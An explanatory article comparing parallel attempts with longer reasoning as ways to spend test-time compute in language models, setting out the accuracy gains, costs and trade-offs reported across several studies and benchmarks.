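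Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and the system always recognizes a correct attempt. The system's accuracy is 40% with one attempt, 64% with two, 87% with four, 98% with eight and almost 100% with sixteen. From 1 to 256 attempts, accuracy rises by an average of 7.5 points per doubling, but the first two doublings add more than 20 points each and the last four add almost nothing.

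Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve out, and imperfect selection can flatten it sooner. Anthropic's gains from majority voting, for example, leveled off before its gains from a scoring model. Scores also typically level off as a single model reasons for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

The o3-preview test had only two settings, so it can't show where the gains leveled off. Even if every doubling of the number of attempts had added the same 1.6 points, each doubling would have cost twice as much as the one before. Going from 6 to 12 attempts would have cost about $1,700 for each additional puzzle solved, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 about $290,000.

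Google has published a fuller curve for Deep Think. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots its score against test-time compute on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of olympiad-level problems graded by human experts. The score of the January 2026 version climbs steadily to about 90%, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further point took more additional compute than the last.

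The curve is much less regular on FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises. The score reaches 30% early, then fluctuates and ends at about 38%. Both charts show total compute, so they don't separate the effect of parallel attempts from that of longer reasoning.

Luong and Mirrokni also tested Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on Deep Think. Aletheia drafts a solution, checks it with a verifier, then revises it or, if the flaws are serious, starts again. It scored just above 90% on the olympiad problems and about 46% on the PhD-level exercises, both higher than Deep Think alone, and Luong and Mirrokni report that it needed less compute. Aletheia can also search the web, which may account for part of its lead. Still, the result suggests that a system can gain more from checking its work than from just using more compute.

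### Waiting time and cost in ultra

For GPT-5.6's ultra setting, OpenAI measures waiting time from the root agent alone but counts every agent's tokens toward the cost. This matches what a user experiences, since the user waits for one answer but pays for all the agents' work.

OpenAI reports higher scores for a given waiting time. On all three benchmarks where it compared ultra with a single agent, adding agents produced better results in less time. OpenAI says the tradeoff is higher token use, and it doesn't claim a better score for the same money.

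OpenAI simulated both the waiting times and the costs, based on how the models behave in production. It assumed "fast API speeds" for the waiting times but regular prices for the costs. If "fast API speeds" refers to its Fast mode, which doubles the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user who wanted the simulated speed would pay about twice the simulated cost. The mismatch applies to both one agent and four, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them.

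OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch requests, which it processes later, and this discount covers the older Pro models too. Someone who runs many attempts this way halves the bill but gives up the speed advantage of parallel compute.

### What the same scores cost later

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA Diamond using the compute of 256 attempts per question. Each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens, for a total of at most 16.4 million tokens per question. These would cost at most $246 at $15 per million output tokens, the price Willison lists for the model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The actual cost was probably much lower, because many attempts would have stopped before the limit.

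Grok 4 scored 87.5% on GPQA without parallel attempts in July 2025, five months after Anthropic published its result. A year later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, scored 92.3%. Luna launched at $6 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced a cut to $1.20, effective July 30, 2026. At that price, the output of a full 64,000-token attempt costs less than 8 cents. For attempts of equal length, Luna is 3,200 times cheaper than the Claude system, because it needs one attempt instead of 256 and each token costs 12.5 times less.

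Ordinary models took longer to pass o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on part of the benchmark's public data but did not train the released version on it directly. GPT-5, released that August, scored 65.7% at $0.51 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

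OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 97.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July 2026. At Sol's launch price, an attempt as long as one of o3-preview's, about 56,000 tokens, would cost $1.68. Sol may need longer attempts to reach its best score, but attempts ten times as long would still cost only about $17 per puzzle, compared with $4,560 for o3-preview. Some of the improvement may come from exposure to the benchmark's public puzzles, which have been online for years.

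GPT-5.4 Pro's lead on ARC-AGI-2 was also short-lived. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.5% there, 9.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, and its launch price per token was one-sixth of Pro's.

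## Do parallel attempts beat longer reasoning at the same cost?

At the same cost, longer reasoning usually helps more until an attempt is long enough to work through the problem. Beyond that point, parallel attempts tend to add more, provided the system can reliably choose among them.

A fair test would give parallel attempts and longer reasoning the same model and the same total compute, including the compute used to select an answer. Selection can take up a large part of that total. In pilot runs by Yang and colleagues, a model that judged candidate answers wrote about 15,000 to 62,000 tokens each time. Of the seven earlier studies in their survey that used a judge, only two counted the judge's compute.

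### Three meanings of "sequential"

Three studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different sequential procedures. All three matched the number of tokens the model wrote. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found parallel attempts about 22 points ahead of longer thinking. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found sequential reasoning ahead in 43 of 45 comparisons. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that voting could not replace step-by-step reasoning.

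| Study | Sequential side | Parallel side | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | One attempt, forced to go on whenever it tries to stop | Several attempts of normal length, with a vote | Parallel |
| Sharma and Chopra | Three to nine short attempts, each revising the earlier ones | The same number of separate short attempts, with a vote | Sequential |
| Sinha and colleagues | One answer with written reasoning | Many answers without written reasoning, with a vote | Sequential |

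Ghosal and colleagues tested three small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to reason on output from the larger DeepSeek-R1. To lengthen the reasoning, they replaced each end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait". On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% when it stopped on its own, after an average of 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Splitting 16,000 tokens among separate attempts gave about 92%.

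The budget of 16,000 tokens was more than 40 times what the model normally used on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The test therefore compared about 40 normal attempts with one attempt that was forced to continue long past its normal end. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the same budget was only six times the normal length, and the score fell much less, from 83.2% to 78.3%. A fairer comparison on GSM8K would use the score at the best stopping point for a single attempt, 87.3%. Parallel attempts still beat that by about five points, but they used nearly 15 times as many tokens.

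In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, the model reviewed its earlier work for errors at each new step. Revision won all but two comparisons with separate attempts, tying one and losing the other by half a point. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B with six attempts scored 76.7% with revision and 30.0% with separate attempts.

Every attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which probably put parallel attempts at a disadvantage. A revision can finish a solution that was cut off, while separate attempts are all cut off at the same length. Consistent with this, revision led by an average of 18.6 points on AIME, where solutions tend to be long, but by only 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. In addition, three of the five models (the two Qwen3 models and Kimi K2) were versions without built-in long reasoning, so revision may have given them what a reasoning model does within a single attempt.

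Parallel attempts and longer reasoning also didn't cost the same. If nine attempts each fill their token limit and every step rereads all the earlier ones, the model reads about 147,000 extra tokens. At the price Yang and colleagues list for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models, reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one. The rereading would double the cost unless the provider discounted stored text.

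Some of the published scores also conflict. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six revisions, ten points higher than with separate attempts. In Sharma and Chopra's comparison of voting rules, the same setup scores at most 56.7%, which would tie with separate attempts.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. The prompt supplied the dictionary and named each entry to look up, so the model had nothing to plan. They sampled multiple answers from Gemma 3 12B without written reasoning, using about as many tokens in total as one answer with reasoning, and took a majority vote. The vote was only slightly more accurate than a single answer without reasoning, and much less accurate than an answer with reasoning.

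Each total depends on the one before, so without intermediate totals most answers are wrong, and a vote can't fix that. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These results compare reasoning with no reasoning. Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether several reasoned attempts beat one longer one, which is what someone deciding whether to pay for a parallel system wants to know.

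The three results are compatible if longer reasoning helps a lot at first, then stops helping and eventually hurts. Sinha and colleagues tested the range where it helps a lot. Sharma and Chopra's attempts were probably still too short, and Ghosal and colleagues extended theirs far past the point where longer reasoning stops helping.

### A test that charged for every call

Yang and colleagues came closest to a fair test in October 2026. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. They ran five cheaper reasoning models and counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls for judging and critique. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, answered each task once.

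On mathematics and programming, a model could answer once, make two attempts and use a rule that required no tokens to choose between them, or make three attempts and judge them itself. It could also work sequentially, criticizing its first answer and then revising it. Longer reasoning was not tested separately, though a single attempt already ran at high effort with a limit of 131,072 tokens. The budgets were upper limits, so actual usage differed.

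| Average change from one attempt, in points (95% interval) | Two attempts, free rule | Three attempts, model judge | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 (−0.7 to 2.0) | +4.0 (0.3 to 7.7) | +0.8 (−1.7 to 3.3) |
| Programming | +6.2 (4.2 to 8.2) | −8.6 (−11.8 to −5.4) | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.0) |
| App workflows | −4.2 (−7.2 to −1.4) | −4.6 (−7.4 to −1.9) | −7.2 (−11.2 to −3.4) |
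| Command line | 0.0 (−5.6 to 5.6) | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.4) | −5.0 (−10.0 to 0.0) |

The revision column covers only two models because a full critique didn't fit in the others' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

On programming tasks, the free rule kept whichever program passed more of the example tests printed in the problem. Across the five models, this solved 31 tasks that a single attempt had missed and failed none that the single attempt had solved, at about twice the cost.

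Three attempts with a judge cost more and did worse, gaining 18 tasks and losing 61. In 56 of the 61 losses, the judge returned no valid choice, so the system submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues then replayed the saved attempts with a simple fallback, which submitted the first available program when judging failed. The fallback turned an 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain at the same cost. Using the printed tests to choose among the same programs gained 6.8 points and cut the cost by 12 to 49%, depending on the model. The team devised the fallback after the main run, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

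In mathematics, three attempts and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 76.7% to 86.7% and the cost per problem from $0.051 to $0.176. Revision reached 80.0% at $0.096, and a vote over the same three attempts would have scored 83.3% at $0.144. Each additional correct answer cost about $1.25 with the judge, $1.35 with revision and $1.40 with the vote. These figures are based on only six, two and four additional correct answers, respectively, which is too few to show that any method is cheaper.

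Switching models was much better value. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% in one attempt at $0.103, which beat Flash with a judge on both accuracy and cost. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as much, Flash with a judge would cost $0.088, less than Opus, but it would still score lower. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks in a single attempt for 1.3 cents each. GPT-OSS-120B needed two attempts and 5.2 cents to solve 97.

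Revision changed very little in mathematics and programming. In 320 runs, it turned two failures into correct answers and two correct answers into failures. One change in each direction happened because a stage ran out of tokens, not because the reasoning got better or worse. Unlike most of Sharma and Chopra's models, these models had already reasoned at length, so revision had less to fix.

In the app workflows, actions change the environment, so the system can't run several attempts and keep the best. Instead, the models wrote several plans, chose one and carried it out. With two plans, GPT-OSS-120B failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 117 of 160 tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 in 159, so their losses mostly reflect formatting problems. Flash improved slightly, from 78 solved workflows to 82 with two plans and 81 with four. When Flash instead reviewed its progress after every second step,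 it solved 55.

Each model ran each task only once per method, so the intervals in the table account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between attempts. Flash's improvement from 46 to 52 mathematics problems would be significant as a single comparison (p = 0.031), but not after correcting for the study's 44 comparisons.

### Tasks with an automatic scorer

The case for parallel attempts is stronger when a program can score every result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 long tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips and completing formal proofs. Most agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours (six hours on one task), and the scoring program picked the best result.

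If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N independent results is approximately

mean + spread × √(2 ln N)

where the spread is the standard deviation. More attempts help only through the second term, which grows very slowly. A higher average helps in full however many attempts there are. The formula also overestimates the gain: for 100 attempts it multiplies the spread by 3.03, while the exact figure is 2.51.

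On a graph node classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a spread of 11.8. The exact multiplier predicts a score of 81.7 for the best of 100 agents, and the measured score was 81.5. Teams of ten agents sharing findings on a forum averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The predicted score for the best of ten teams is 92.1, and the measured score was 95.1.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27%, but much of that came from one proof task, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8. The median gain was about 13%. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. These teams combine parallel attempts with longer reasoning, since the teams run separately while members of each team build on each other's work.

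The comparison matched the number of agents and their hours, but not the tokens they used. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as lone agents, depending on the task, so a customer who pays by the token could pay up to about twice as much for the teams.

Wang and colleagues tested longer sessions only on the graph task. Agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two six-hour agents averaged 57.6, at the same cost as one twelve-hour agent. The six-hour scores came from halfway through the twelve-hour runs, so agents that knew they had only six hours might have done better.

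This advantage disappears without the scorer. Picking one of the two six-hour results at random would give an average of 52.0, slightly less than one twelve-hour agent. Most ordinary questions have no such scorer. Even in this study, agents on two of the tasks received no score before the deadline, so the best-of-N results on those tasks are closer to coverage.

### Longer reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

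Recent models let the user set how much they reason, which is a more natural way to control sequential compute than inserting "Wait". Artificial Analysis, an AI testing company, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six effort levels in two setups. In one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

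| Reasoning effort | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task | Output tokens, whole index | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
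| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Intelligence Index, longer reasoning shows the same diminishing returns as parallel attempts. Going from low to medium effort added 9 points with 77% more output tokens, or about 11 points per doubling of tokens. Going from medium to maximum added 5 points with three times the tokens, or about 3 per doubling. At $50 per million tokens, the output for the whole index cost about $515 at low effort and $2,715 at maximum. Including input, the average cost per task at maximum effort was $6.24.

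On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning reduced the total cost. With hidden reasoning preserved, the cost fell with each increase in effort, and maximum effort cost 26% less than none. With notes only, the cost moved up and down but was lowest at maximum effort, which also had the highest score. This is probably because the puzzles are games with many turns, and a model that plans well needs fewer of them. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

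ARC Prize didn't test parallel attempts. In the notes-only setup, though, a single run at any lower effort setting scored worse and cost more than one at maximum effort, so running several in parallel probably wouldn't do better at the same cost. Preserving the reasoning made a bigger difference, raising the maximum-effort score by 36 points and cutting the cost by a third, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

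However, higher reasoning effort doesn't always help agents. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sayash Kapoor and others in which higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

### Choosing between them

For tasks with a scorer, the normal model gives a rough threshold for when longer attempts beat more attempts. Doubling the number of attempts raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations from one to two, 0.33 from 10 to 20, and 0.24 from 100 to 200. If the standard deviation stays the same, doubling the length of each attempt is better only when it raises the average score by more than this. On the graph task, the model predicts that a second six-hour agent would add about 6 points, while running one agent for six more hours added 0.7. Longer attempts become easier to justify as the number of attempts grows, because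 each doubling of the number adds less.

Yang and colleagues show that revision also has a threshold. If it corrects a share r of wrong answers and makes a share d of right ones wrong, it raises the score only when the model's initial accuracy is below r/(r + d). For example, revision that corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones helps a model that starts below 80% accuracy and harms one that starts above it. Revision is therefore more likely to help weaker models, or when a failed test shows which answers need work.

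When there is no scorer to choose among parallel attempts, voting suits questions where the model's most common answer is right. If that answer is wrong because the model skipped steps, longer reasoning can correct it. Longer reasoning also suits tasks whose actions can't be undone, since several attempts would mean several sets of actions.

Parallel attempts have the advantage when time is short. Two simultaneous extra-high-effort attempts by GPT-6 Astra would use about 19% more output tokens than one maximum-effort attempt but finish in roughly half the time.
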